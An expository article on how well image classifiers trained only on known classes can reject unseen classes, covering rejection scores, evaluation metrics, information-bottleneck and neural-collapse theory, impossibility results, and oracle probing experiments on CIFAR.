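# Features learned only from known classes: how well they reject unseen classes, and what training on unknown-class samples changes

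## The problem of rejecting unseen classes and how success is measured

An image classifier assigns each picture to one class from a list fixed before training. If the list is cat, dog and truck, a photograph of an airplane belongs to none of the classes, and the classifier should reject it. An ordinary neural network has no output for rejection. It divides a total probability of one among cat, dog and truck and picks the class with the largest share, quite possibly "truck" with high confidence. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, blamed this closed design for the confident labels that networks of the time gave to meaningless images.

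Suppose a classifier is trained on labelled images of cats, dogs and trucks. These are the known classes, which it must recognise. Airplane is an unseen class because it is absent from training, and the system should reject images of airplanes. Deciding whether an input belongs to any known class is called open-set detection. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a recent benchmark for the task, notes that it is often also called out-of-distribution detection. Open-set recognition also requires the system to identify which known class an input belongs to. *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) defines this formally as returning a probability for each known class and a separate score for whether the image belongs to any of them.

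The same situation arises in classifying epileptic seizures. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026) sets it up for a classifier that sorts seizures by type from recordings of brain activity and may encounter a type that was left out of training.

### Features, last layer and score

The detector's encoder is everything in the network before the last layer. It turns the picture into a vector of numbers, called features (128 of them in the small network that Vaze and colleagues used for the standard tests). The last layer turns the features into one raw number, called a logit, for each known class. The detector then computes a rejection score from the features or the logits and compares it with a threshold to accept or reject the picture.

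Garrepalli (2022), in *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, pointed out that the features must contain enough information to tell airplanes from the known classes, and the score must extract it. The first requirement can fail if the encoder has learned to separate trucks from cats and dogs by hard edges and the absence of fur. An airplane might then produce the same features as a truck, and no score could tell them apart, since every score is computed from those features. The second can fail if one of the 128 numbers responds to wings but the score gives it no more weight than the other 127, most of which vary for unrelated reasons. A better score can repair only this second failure. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe the same two failures for scores that measure distances between features.

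### The loss and the scores

Write $f(x)$ for the features of picture $x$, and $w_k$ and $b_k$ for the weights and the offset that the last layer holds for class $k$. With $K$ known classes, the logits and the probabilities are

$$z_k = w_k^\top f(x) + b_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

The second expression is the softmax. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy, which for a picture whose correct class is $y$ equals

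$$L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}.$$

If the network gives a truck picture a probability of 0.94 for truck, the loss is about 0.06, compared with 2.3 at a probability of 0.1. The sum in the loss covers only the known classes. The loss therefore does not directly reward the encoder for representing how a truck differs from an unseen class such as airplane, so some researchers expect classifiers to discard such differences.

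The oldest of the common rejection scores for deep networks is the maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed as a baseline:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k p_k.$$

A close relative skips the softmax and takes the maximum logit:

$$s_{\text{logit}}(x) = \max_k z_k.$$

The maximum softmax probability and the maximum logit can lead to different decisions. Suppose a truck picture gets logits of 9 for truck, 6 for cat and 5 for dog, while a picture of an airplane, an unseen class, gets 4, 1 and 0. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, which are the same for both pictures, so both get a probability of 0.94 for truck. Their maximum logits differ, at 9 for the truck and 4 for the airplane. Vaze and colleagues argued for using the logit because, as training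 proceeded, the feature vectors of known-class pictures grew longer than those of unseen-class pictures, and the softmax cancels much of that difference.

A third score ignores the last layer and works on the features themselves. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, assumed that the features of each known class form a bell-shaped cloud, with a different centre for each class but the same shape for all. From the $N$ training pictures, of which $N_k$ belong to class $k$, they computed the centres and the shared covariance matrix, which records how widely the features scatter in each direction:

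$$\mu_k = \frac{1}{N_k} \sum_{i:\,y_i = k} f(x_i), \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N} \sum_k \sum_{i:\,y_i = k} (f(x_i)-\mu_k)(f(x_i)-\mu_k)^\top.$$

The score is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest centre:

$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \max_k \; -(f(x)-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_k).$$

The inverse matrix rescales each direction by its normal scatter. A deviation of 2 adds 1 to the squared distance along a direction where the variance is 4, but 16 where the variance is 0.25. Even a small deviation can therefore add a lot to the distance if known-class pictures rarely vary in that direction. The covariance comes only from cats, dogs and trucks, so the formula cannot identify which directions matter for airplanes. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes a later variant, Mahalanobis++, which first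 rescales every feature vector to length one and so removes the differences in length that help the maximum logit.

### Measuring success

For all three scores, a higher number means that the picture looks more familiar, so *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) uses the term "familiarity score". Success is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen known-class picture gets a higher familiarity score than a randomly chosen unseen-class picture. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

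If four known-class pictures score 9, 7, 6 and 4, and four unseen-class pictures score 8, 5, 3 and 2, there are 16 ways to pair one picture from each group. The 9 is higher than all four unseen-class scores, the 7 and the 6 are each higher than three, and the 4 is higher than two. The known-class picture therefore scores higher in 12 of the 16 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.75.

Hendrycks and Gimpel explained that plain accuracy would be a poor substitute for the AUROC. If 95 of 100 test pictures come from known classes, a detector that accepts everything is right 95% of the time but rejects none of the five pictures from unseen classes. The AUROC also needs no threshold and doesn't require the scores to make sense as probabilities. In one of their experiments, a classifier of handwritten digits was given pure random noise and assigned its top digit an average probability of 91%, but the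 AUROC was still 0.90 because real digits usually scored even higher.

Two other measures are common. FPR95 is the share of unseen-class inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known-class inputs. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) introduced the open-set classification rate curve. At each threshold, it plots the share of known-class inputs that the system both accepts and classifies correctly against the share of unseen-class inputs it accepts.

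In the hand example, accepting at least 95% of the four known pictures means accepting all of them. The threshold is then 4, the unseen pictures with scores 8 and 5 are accepted, and FPR95 is 50%. Suppose also that the known picture with score 6 is a dog that the classifier calls a cat. The AUROC stays at 0.75 because it doesn't depend on the predicted class, but the curve that counts only correctly classified known pictures reaches just three quarters at this threshold. *SmoothOperator* (2026), a study of closely related classes, reports the area under this curve and its height where the system accepts 5% of unseen-class inputs.

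FPR95 values are comparable across papers only if the papers treat the same group as "positive". The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) treats the known classes as positive, as the definition above does, while *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark suite, treats the unseen classes as positive. Swapping the roles leaves the AUROC unchanged but can change FPR95. Read literally, the second convention makes FPR95 the share of known pictures that the detector wrongly rejects when it catches 95% of the unseen ones, which is 75% instead of 50% in the hand example.

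### Kinds of class and kinds of novelty

An obvious remedy for the airplane problem is to add pictures of other things, such as boats and bicycles, to the training set and teach the network to reject them. These samples are called auxiliary outliers. Dhamija and colleagues call their classes "known unknowns" and the classes that appear only at test time "unknown unknowns". The best-known method, outlier exposure, trains the classifier to give uniform class probabilities on the auxiliary outliers. Boats and bicycles are then no longer unseen, but they are not known classes either, because the classifier never has to name them. Airplanes remain unseen. Bendale and Boult had already objected that nobody can collect examples of everything that might turn up, so the value of the remedy depends on how well the network then rejects classes outside the collection.

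The choice of test classes matters a good deal. Koch, Riess and Köhler (2023), in *LORD*, call an evaluation biased if the unknown test images include classes that served as auxiliary outliers in training, and unbiased if they don't. A biased evaluation suits some settings, such as an airport where the same faces of no interest keep passing the camera, but it overstates the performance of methods meant to reject unforeseen classes. Zhang and colleagues require the outlier classes in training and testing to be disjoint. The first version of their benchmark broke this rule, and they concede that this silently turned the task into ordinary supervised classification.

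Unseen classes also differ in how much they resemble the known ones. For a classifier of cats, dogs and trucks, a wolf or a bus is a near unseen class, and a page of handwriting is a far one. In two studies, the Mahalanobis score worked much better on a far class than on a near one. Lee and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes of animals and vehicles, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. The plain form of their score had an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.90 for the maximum softmax probability. Li and colleagues trained a network on the airplanes, cats and trucks from the same collection and tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing, and the dogs largely overlapped the cats in their plot of the features. The networks and the number of training classes also differed between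 the studies, so resemblance may not explain the whole gap.

There is less agreement on how to measure nearness. Vaze and colleagues used the tree of categories behind ImageNet, a very large picture collection, and counted the steps between each candidate class and the thousand known ones. Switching from the distant group to the close one lowered AUROC by 5 to 6 points (hundredths of the full scale), whereas enlarging the set of unseen classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered it by only about 0.6, so the kind of unseen class mattered far more than the number. Zhang and colleagues sorted test collections by content for CIFAR-10, but by how badly detectors did for ImageNet, which makes the near classes in their ImageNet grouping harder by definition.

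A picture can be unfamiliar without belonging to a new class. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a blurry dog, which the classifier should still recognise as a dog. Noise, blur and changes of style that leave the class the same are called covariate shift, and a detector that rejects a picture because of them has made a mistake. In use, covariate shift and new classes can occur together. Li (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, tested methods that keep adjusting a network to degraded pictures while unknown classes are mixed in, and found that they struggle to recognise known classes and reject new ones at the same time.

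### The class-split test

Covariate shift can also make a test misleading. If the known pictures all come from one collection and the unseen ones from another, a detector may score well by reacting to differences in resolution, lighting or framing. According to Wang, Vaze and Han's *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024), researchers have usually tested out-of-distribution detection across collections in this way, while they test open-set recognition on different classes.

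The usual open-set protocol splits the classes of a single dataset into known and unseen. With CIFAR-10, researchers train on six classes and hold back the other four. They then test on new images of the six mixed with images of the four, and the AUROC measures how well the method's score separates the two groups. Because some splits are harder than others, researchers usually average the results over five splits. For the four methods that Vaze and colleagues examined on CIFAR-10, the AUROC had a standard deviation of 1.3 to 1.8 points across splits, so a one-point lead means little unless both methods were tested on the same splits. TinyImageNet, with 20 known and 180 unseen classes, is a harder standard benchmark.

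The protocol is still used, including outside the old benchmarks. *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition* (2026) trained a classifier on ten categories of Baltic plankton and held out eight others, as well as two categories of non-target particles that included bubbles and fibres.

Results can depend on the score as much as on the features. In 2021, Vaze and colleagues raised the AUROC on the six-class CIFAR-10 split from 0.901 to 0.936 by replacing the maximum softmax probability with the maximum logit. *TriScore* (2026) found that the softmax did slightly better than the logit on its version of that split, 0.855 to 0.847, though the logit did better on the three other splits it tested. AUROC can also hide a high false positive rate, as the softmax score that reached 0.855 had an FPR95 of 70%.

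A low AUROC therefore does not show whether the encoder has lost the difference between trucks and airplanes or the features still contain it in a form that the score does not detect. Garrepalli proposed the oracle detector to distinguish these cases. It is a second classifier trained, for measurement only, on the features of known and unseen classes together. If it separates them, the features contain the necessary information. A deployed system could not use this method because it requires labelled examples of the unseen classes.

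Training with auxiliary outliers may change what the encoder learns. If the classifier of cats, dogs and trucks is also trained with boats and bicycles as outliers, the test is whether it gets better at rejecting airplanes, or only at rejecting boats and bicycles.

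## What theory says a classifier keeps and discards

Suppose an encoder learns only from cats, dogs and trucks, without unknown-class samples such as boats or bicycles. A well-known argument from information theory predicts that it will keep almost nothing about a picture beyond its class, so unseen classes such as airplanes should be hard to reject. In practice rejection works better than that, so some step in the argument must be weaker than it looks.

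### The information argument

Garrepalli reasoned that telling $K$ classes apart takes only about $\log_2 K$ bits, so a classifier should discard everything else in the picture. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so eight equally common classes take three bits. The six known classes of the CIFAR-10 split take 2.58 bits on average.

Training does push the features towards holding those 2.58 bits. Write $Y$ for the class of a random training picture $X$, and $Z = f(X)$ for its features. The entropy $H(Y)$ measures the uncertainty about the class before anyone looks at the features, and $H(Y \mid Z)$ measures the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference is the mutual information $I(Y;Z)$. The average cross-entropy, converted to bits, can never fall below $H(Y \mid Z)$, so

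$$I(Y;Z) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z) \;\ge\; H(Y) - \frac{\mathbb{E}[L]}{\ln 2}.$$

*The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian* (2019) gives the general result that minimising the cross-entropy maximises the information the features hold about the label. In a six-class network, an average loss of 0.06 nats is 0.09 bits, so the features hold at least 2.50 of the 2.58 bits of label information. Once the loss reaches zero, they hold all 2.58 bits, and no further information about the picture can lower the loss.

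Let $U$ indicate whether a picture comes from a known or an unseen class. Every training picture comes from a known class, so during training $U$ has zero entropy and $I(U;Z)$ is zero for every encoder. An encoder that represents wings and one that ignores them can reach the same training loss, and nothing in the training set favours the first.

Whatever the encoder drops, the score cannot bring back. At test time $U$ does vary, and the score $S$ depends on the picture only through the features, so the four quantities form a chain $U \to X \to Z \to S$. The data-processing inequality then gives

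$$I(U;S) \;\le\; I(U;Z) \;\le\; I(U;X).$$

Suppose that half of all airplane pictures produce features with the same distribution as truck features, and the other half produce features clearly different from those of any truck. The best possible score computed from these features ranks the distinct half below every truck and separates the rest from trucks no better than chance. Its AUROC for trucks against airplanes is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$. A higher AUROC would require a different encoder or a score that uses an earlier layer.

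Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, turned the argument into a theorem. They divided a picture into features that determine its class and independent features that stay constant throughout training, such as the fact that every training picture is an X-ray. They then assumed that training minimises

$$I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Z;Y).$$

The first term penalises every bit of information the encoder keeps, the second rewards information about the class, and $\beta$ sets their relative weight. Any features that suffice for classification and minimise this quantity contain no information about the constant part. The paper's example is a classifier that labels Barney, a purple cartoon character, as a dinosaur and ignores his colour. Wings are constant in the same sense if no cat, dog or truck has them.

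### What pushes information out

Cross-entropy, however, works like only the second term of the quantity in that theorem and has no counterpart to the first, so it doesn't penalize an encoder for representing wings. The encoder also has room to represent them, since 128 features in the usual 32-bit format take up 4,096 bits and the class needs only 2.58. The loss allows the encoder to discard information beyond the class but doesn't force it to. Yang and colleagues conceded that full compression may not occur in practice, and added a weaker version of their result for partial compression.

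Other parts of training can also push a network to discard information. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017) reports an experiment on handwritten digits covered with random clutter, in which the network's weights could store only a limited amount of information about the training set. As the limit tightened, the features held less information about the clutter but as much as before about the digit. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) name common forms of this pressure: weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights; dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training; and random cropping and recolouring of the pictures. How far an encoder compresses may therefore depend on settings that are not part of the information argument.

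Invertible networks show that a classifier doesn't have to discard information about its input. *i-RevNet* (2018) introduced a classifier that keeps all information about the picture in every layer before the last. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) removed the last layer's projection too. Its network turns a picture into as many numbers as the picture contains, uses the first thousand as logits for the thousand ImageNet classes, and leaves the rest unused. The network's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, compared with 30.4% for ResNet18, a small standard network, and 24.7% for the larger ResNet50.

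The same experiment also supports part of the pessimistic argument. Jacobsen and colleagues combined the logits of one picture with the unused numbers of another and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second picture but had exactly the same logits as the first. For an ordinary network, ResNet152, they used gradient search to find similar pictures with nearly matching logits. They attributed this to cross-entropy, which does not train a network to account for everything in a picture that bears on its class. In the invertible network, a score that uses only the logits cannot reflect most of what a person sees, even though the full list of numbers contains all of it.

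Researchers have long disagreed about whether ordinary networks discard information as they train. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) recount the dispute in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that small networks first fit the labels and then enter a long compression phase. A year later, Saxe and colleagues found no such phase in networks with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In 2019, Gabrié and colleagues found that compression can occur with ReLU if the input mixes relevant and irrelevant information. The dispute is partly due to the quantity being measured. According to *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025), the information between input and features in a network without randomness is in theory either constant or infinite, so measured changes may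 reflect the estimator. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) considers many of the earlier analyses unreliable, even on whether a compression phase exists.

These studies therefore don't establish that encoders end up near the 2.58-bit minimum. Spiridonov and colleagues found that a layer's input is generally harder to reconstruct in deeper layers, but networks with random weights lose information too, and the effect of training varied between architectures.

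### Dietterich's puzzle

Thomas Dietterich, who advised Garrepalli's work, met the problem while building a system to identify insects from streams. It recognised 54 classes with about 90% accuracy, but the world has roughly 76,000 species of freshwater insects, and nets also bring up leaves and small stones. In 2011 his group estimated an equal error rate of 20% for new classes, meaning that at the threshold where the two error rates were equal, the system rejected a fifth of known specimens and accepted a fifth of new ones, so the classifier was unusable without a better way to reject new classes.

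Dietterich's 2021 talk *A Representation Analysis of Image Anomaly Detection* reviewed scores that use a classifier's own outputs, such as the maximum logit. These scores work fairly well, but Dietterich wrote that "This should not work", because the classifier should have discarded everything irrelevant to its task. He saw no reason why features did not become ever more specialised and lose the power to detect novelty, and concluded, "We have no theory why." He tentatively guessed that it was luck. Large networks may fit the training images so easily that the gradients, which drive the weight updates, vanish before the encoder has discarded much.

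The guess is easy to follow in the formula for the gradient. Differentiating the cross-entropy with respect to the features gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left(p_k - \mathbf{1}[k=y]\right) w_k,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[k=y]$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. For the truck picture with a probability of 0.94, the coefficients are about −0.06 for truck, 0.05 for cat and 0.02 for dog. At a probability of 0.999, none of them exceeds 0.001 in size. The signal fades as the network grows confident.

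The formula also limits the signal's direction. The coefficients always add up to zero, so with three classes the gradient lies in a plane spanned by differences between the weight vectors. In a space of 128 features, at least 126 perpendicular directions receive no direct signal to keep or erase what they represent. What they represent can still change, because the encoder computes all its features with shared weights and weight decay shrinks those weights. Information about wings could remain there from the random starting weights or arise as a by-product of learning something else. This is a plausible account of Dietterich's guess, though it doesn't predict how much information survives.

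### Neural collapse with three classes

If training continues after the network classifies every training picture correctly, the gradients shrink but don't quite reach zero, and the features keep changing. Papyan, Han and Donoho discovered the end state in 2020 and called it neural collapse, according to *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (2026). *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists four properties. The features of each class converge to a single point. These points, measured from their common centre, spread out as symmetrically as possible. The last layer's weight vectors line up with them. The classifier ends up choosing the class whose point is nearest to the picture's features.

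For $K$ equally large classes, the second property fixes the angle between any two class directions $v_i$ and $v_j$ of length one:

$$v_i^\top v_j = -\frac{1}{K-1} \quad (i \ne j).$$

With cats, dogs and trucks this is $-1/2$, the cosine of 120 degrees. The three vectors point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, for example

$$v_{\text{cat}} = (1,\,0), \qquad v_{\text{dog}} = \left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad v_{\text{truck}} = \left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),$$

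and they lie in a plane. All training pictures now occupy three points of that plane, and the other 126 directions of a 128-dimensional feature space are empty.

Neural collapse describes only training features, so it doesn't determine where an unseen picture lies. We can add one of the empty directions as a third coordinate that responds to wings. Each weight vector points in the direction of its class and has length 6, and there are no offsets. The logits for several imaginary pictures are as follows.

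| Picture | Features | Logits: cat, dog, truck | Highest probability | Distance to nearest class point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | (−0.50, −0.87, 0) | −3, −3, 6 | 0.9998 | 0 |
| Airplane with wings and nothing truck-like | (0, 0, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 1.41 |
| The same, if the encoder drops wings | (0, 0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Airplane with wings and half the truck features | (−0.25, −0.43, 1) | −1.5, −1.5, 3 | 0.98 | 1.12 |
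| Airplane with wings and all the truck features | (−0.50, −0.87, 1) | −3, −3, 6 | 0.9998 | 1 |
| The same, if the encoder drops wings | (−0.50, −0.87, 0) | −3, −3, 6 | 0.9998 | 0 |

An airplane whose distinctive features, such as its wings, lie entirely outside the plane is easy to reject because its logits are zero. They are zero because the picture has no features of a cat, a dog or a truck, and they stay zero if the encoder drops the wings. This may be part of the answer to Dietterich's puzzle. Even an encoder that represents only what the known classes require can help detect a picture from an unseen class if the picture lacks those features.

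The airplane is harder to reject when it shares features with trucks. If it has half of a truck's features, its highest probability is still 0.98, although its maximum logit is 3, well below a truck's 6. If it has all of them, its logits equal a truck's. Only a score that uses the third coordinate can then reject it, provided the encoder has kept information about the wings.

A middle case is probably more realistic, where the response to wings is shrunken but not absent. If the airplane with all the truck features reaches only 0.02 in the third coordinate, its ordinary distance hardly changes, but its Mahalanobis distance could change more. If known pictures have a variance of 0.0001 in that direction, the wings add $0.02^2/0.0001 = 4$ to the squared Mahalanobis distance. In practice, people often add a small constant to every variance so that they can invert the covariance matrix reliably.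 With a constant of 0.01, the wings add only about 0.04.

In a 2026 paper, Yang and colleagues proved a general version of this failure. They assumed that known and unseen pictures have a discrepancy of at most $\varepsilon$ within the space spanned by the classes, and that both have an average squared length of at most $\tau^2$ outside it. The distributions of a nearest-neighbour distance score on the two groups then differ by at most $\varepsilon + 4\tau^2$. They derived a similar bound for the maximum softmax probability. The bounds are informative only when both $\varepsilon$ and $\tau^2$ are small. Yang and colleagues offer them as an explanation of why scores fail and don't claim that no other rule could recover the signal.

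They also checked how often these conditions arise, using eight image collections that each have a single visual style, such as tissue slides, satellite photographs and rocks. In six of them, the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50 effectively varied in about as many directions as there were classes (0.86 to 1.15 times as many). For rocks and household waste, whose classes are visually diverse, there were about 62 and 13 times as many directions as classes. Yet in 38 of 40 training runs with cross-entropy, the features of inputs that the detector should reject had more squared length outside the class directions than those of known inputs, so training had suppressed the difference in these networks without erasing it.

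The theory doesn't establish how close an ordinary network comes to full collapse. Most of the proofs treat the features as free variables that an optimiser can place anywhere. *CÆNL* (2026) points out that this ignores how a real, finite network learns its features, and that in some deeper versions of the model, a solution with even fewer dimensions does better than neural collapse. According to *MahaVar* (2026), complete collapse requires training long past zero training error, but the trend towards it appears earlier and across many architectures. An encoder whose training stops early may keep more spare variation than the triangle suggests. Testing whether this helps rejection requires experiments that vary the degree of collapse.

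### Outputs for classes without samples

One way to handle unseen classes is to give the network spare outputs, in the hope that it will assign images from those classes, such as airplanes, to them. *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes what happens to such outputs when no training images belong to them. The analysis covers $K$ classes, all of which have a weight vector and an offset in the loss, but only the first $K_1$ have samples.

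The theorem assumes that the features are free variables, that features and weight vectors have length one, that the feature space has at least $K_1$ dimensions, and that the loss is averaged first within each known class and then across the classes, so that large classes don't dominate. As the cross-entropy approaches its minimum, the known classes form the usual symmetric arrangement, with a cosine of $-1/(K_1-1)$ between any two. The weight vectors of the empty classes merge into a single vector, which becomes perpendicular to those of all the known classes.

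The weight vectors of empty classes merge because no sample attracts them and every training sample repels them all in the same way. Training also shifts their offsets without limit, which keeps lowering their logits. With three known classes, the spare outputs end up sharing one direction perpendicular to the triangle, and that direction has no special connection with wings. Even an airplane whose features pointed exactly along it would get a low logit from these outputs because of their offsets. A spare output needs samples that attract it before it can serve as a detector.

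Li and colleagues trained ResNet18 for 1,000 epochs on three of CIFAR-10's ten classes and left the other seven empty, with no training images. With cross-entropy, the average cosine between weight vectors was −0.43 for the known classes (the limit is −0.5) and 0.56 for the empty classes (the limit is 1). A loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question came much closer, at −0.50 and 0.999. Training with cross-entropy therefore moves toward these limits but can still be some way from them after 1,000 epochs.

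The theorem covers training features and weight vectors. It doesn't determine where the encoder puts a picture from an unseen class, so it doesn't establish whether such pictures can be rejected. It assumes that the network rescales features to length one, which makes rejection a little easier. For the last airplane with visible wings in the table, rescaling reduces the truck logit from 6 to 4.2 because the wings use up part of the fixed length.

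### What no method can guarantee

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that no method, with any encoder, can be guaranteed to reject unseen inputs after training only on known ones, unless someone first specifies which unseen inputs matter. Any score that maps a picture to one number gives many different pictures the same value, even if the score is built with perfect knowledge of how known pictures are distributed. One can therefore construct a second source that produces different pictures but yields each value exactly as often as the known source does. At each threshold the detector rejects equal shares of both, so the AUROC is 0.5.

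Suppose the known source produces four pictures with probability 1/4 each, and each picture's score is that probability. A second source that always produces the first picture also gets a score of 1/4 every time, so no threshold separates the two sources. Similarly, if the unseen inputs were all recombined pictures like those of Jacobsen and colleagues, built to have the same logits as known test pictures, every score computed from logits would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

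Natural unseen classes rarely overlap with the known classes as they do in the four-picture case, where the second source produces only pictures that the known source also produces. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath considered such overlap implausible for the usual benchmarks. For example, nobody would expect the source of CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles to ever produce a house number, even with infinitely many draws. Without overlap, a perfect model of the known pictures would give every house number a probability of zero and reach an AUROC of 1. Some real generative models instead assign house numbers a higher probability than CIFAR-10's own pictures, and Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath therefore attributed such failures to errors in estimating the probabilities.

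In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), which extends a 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues call detection learnable if a single algorithm, trained only on known classes, gets arbitrarily close to the best available detector as its training set grows, for every combination of known and unseen sources in a given collection. If the collection includes every possible combination, detection is not learnable, because known and unseen classes can overlap. For example, some blurred pictures might occur in both a known and an unseen class. The best rule accepts them when unseen inputs are rare and rejects them when unseen inputs are common. The training set looks the same in both situations, so no algorithm can determine from it which rule is best.

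Even when known and unseen classes do not overlap, detection can be unlearnable. Fang and colleagues proved this for families of detectors with limited complexity, a property that normally guarantees success in supervised learning. For fully connected networks without overlap, they found that detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but the number of possible inputs is enormous. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values with 256 levels each, so there are $256^{3072}$ possible images, a number with about 7,400 digits. With so many possible inputs, a guarantee that holds as the training set grows without limit has little practical value. They also showed that detection is learnable for images when the unseen ones differ clearly from the known ones in both content and style. They advised researchers not to expect a universal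 detector and to design different algorithms for different settings.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened the negative result and then looked for ways around it. They disproved a conjecture of Fang and colleagues and showed that, without overlap, detection can be unlearnable even if the algorithm can use as many samples as each case requires. Any finite sample is consistent with infinitely many combinations of known and unseen sources, and a detector that guards against all of them must reject too many known inputs.

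The answer changes if every unseen input lies more than a given distance $\tau$ from every known one. A detector can then accept whatever falls within $\tau$ of a training sample and reject the rest. It never accepts an unseen input, and with enough samples it accepts nearly all known ones. Garov and Chaudhuri proved similar results for data whose probability density varies smoothly, where unseen inputs may come close to known ones. They suggested that practical detectors succeed because real data have properties like these and because benchmarks test average cases, whereas the theorems concern the worst case.

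The impossibility results imply that success in detecting airplanes depends on how they differ from trucks, and that a high AUROC on one set of unseen classes guarantees nothing about an arbitrary other set. They don't imply that detection will fail, or show that the encoder has lost anything, since they would apply to a perfect encoder too. The encoder matters for the positive results because a detector that measures distances between features needs airplanes and trucks to be far apart in feature space, even if their images are far apart. In the example with shrunken wings, the gap between their features was 0.02.

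All these theorems concern detectors trained without any samples to reject. Auxiliary outliers provide such samples, but a guarantee for airplanes would still need an assumption linking airplanes to the boats and bicycles in the training set.

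## Probing trained features for information about unseen classes

An experiment can measure how much information about airplanes an encoder keeps after training only on cats, dogs and trucks, and theory doesn't settle the question. Garrepalli's oracle detector is a probe, which is a classifier trained on the features of an existing network. The experiments are from a 2020 master's thesis, so they used networks of that time.

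### Two oracles for small pictures

Garrepalli split CIFAR-10 into six known and four unseen classes, and CIFAR-100, which has narrower classes, into 80 known and 20 unseen. Garrepalli then trained a ResNet34 classifier, whose encoder outputs 512 features, on 60% of the known-class pictures with ordinary cross-entropy. The remaining known-class pictures were split evenly between a validation set and a test set, both of which also included pictures of the unseen classes.

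The oracle detector was a random forest of 1,000 decision trees. Each tree sorts pictures by comparing their features with a series of thresholds, for example checking whether feature 37 exceeds 0.8, and the forest combines the trees' results into a probability that the picture belongs to an unseen class. Garrepalli trained the forest on the labelled validation features and measured its AUROC on the test set. The encoder stayed fixed, so the forest could use only information already in the features.

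To find out how much better the features could be, Garrepalli trained another ResNet34 on all the classes, including those the test treats as unseen. Garrepalli then trained a new forest on this network's features, called an oracle representation, to estimate how well the same architecture could separate known from unseen classes if the encoder were also trained on the unseen ones.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
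|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit, ordinary features | 0.776 | 0.717 |
| Oracle detector, ordinary features | 0.905 | 0.789 |
| Oracle detector, oracle representation | 0.987 | 0.809 |
| Gap due to the score (second row minus first) | 0.129 | 0.072 |
| Gap due to the features (third row minus second) | 0.082 | 0.020 |
| Remaining distance to a perfect AUROC | 0.013 | 0.191 |

Dietterich calculated both gaps in the 2021 talk and concluded that classifiers' features contain information that the scores of the time did not extract. On CIFAR-10, the maximum logit's AUROC is 0.224 below a perfect score of 1. The scoring method accounts for 58% of that shortfall and the features for 37%.

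The CIFAR-100 figures are harder to interpret. The score accounts for 25% of the 0.283 shortfall and the features for only 7%. The remaining 68% persists even for a network trained on all 100 classes. Because that network did hardly better than the ordinary encoder, the small feature gap is weak evidence that the ordinary encoder kept nearly all the information about the unseen classes.

Other scores did worse than the maximum logit on the same CIFAR-10 features. The maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.734. The local outlier factor, which compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours, had an AUROC of 0.443, which is worse than guessing. The forest reached 0.905, so the local outlier factor's low AUROC does not mean that the encoder had lost all information about unseen classes.

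### Weaknesses of the oracle measurements

The forest had a large advantage over any real detector because it learned from labelled pictures of the same classes it later had to detect. If airplanes were among them, it could learn which combinations of features airplanes produce and use those to recognise new airplanes. An AUROC of 0.905 shows that the features of known and unseen classes differ, but a score designed without such examples may never come close to that AUROC. A harder test would train the forest on some unseen classes and measure it on others.

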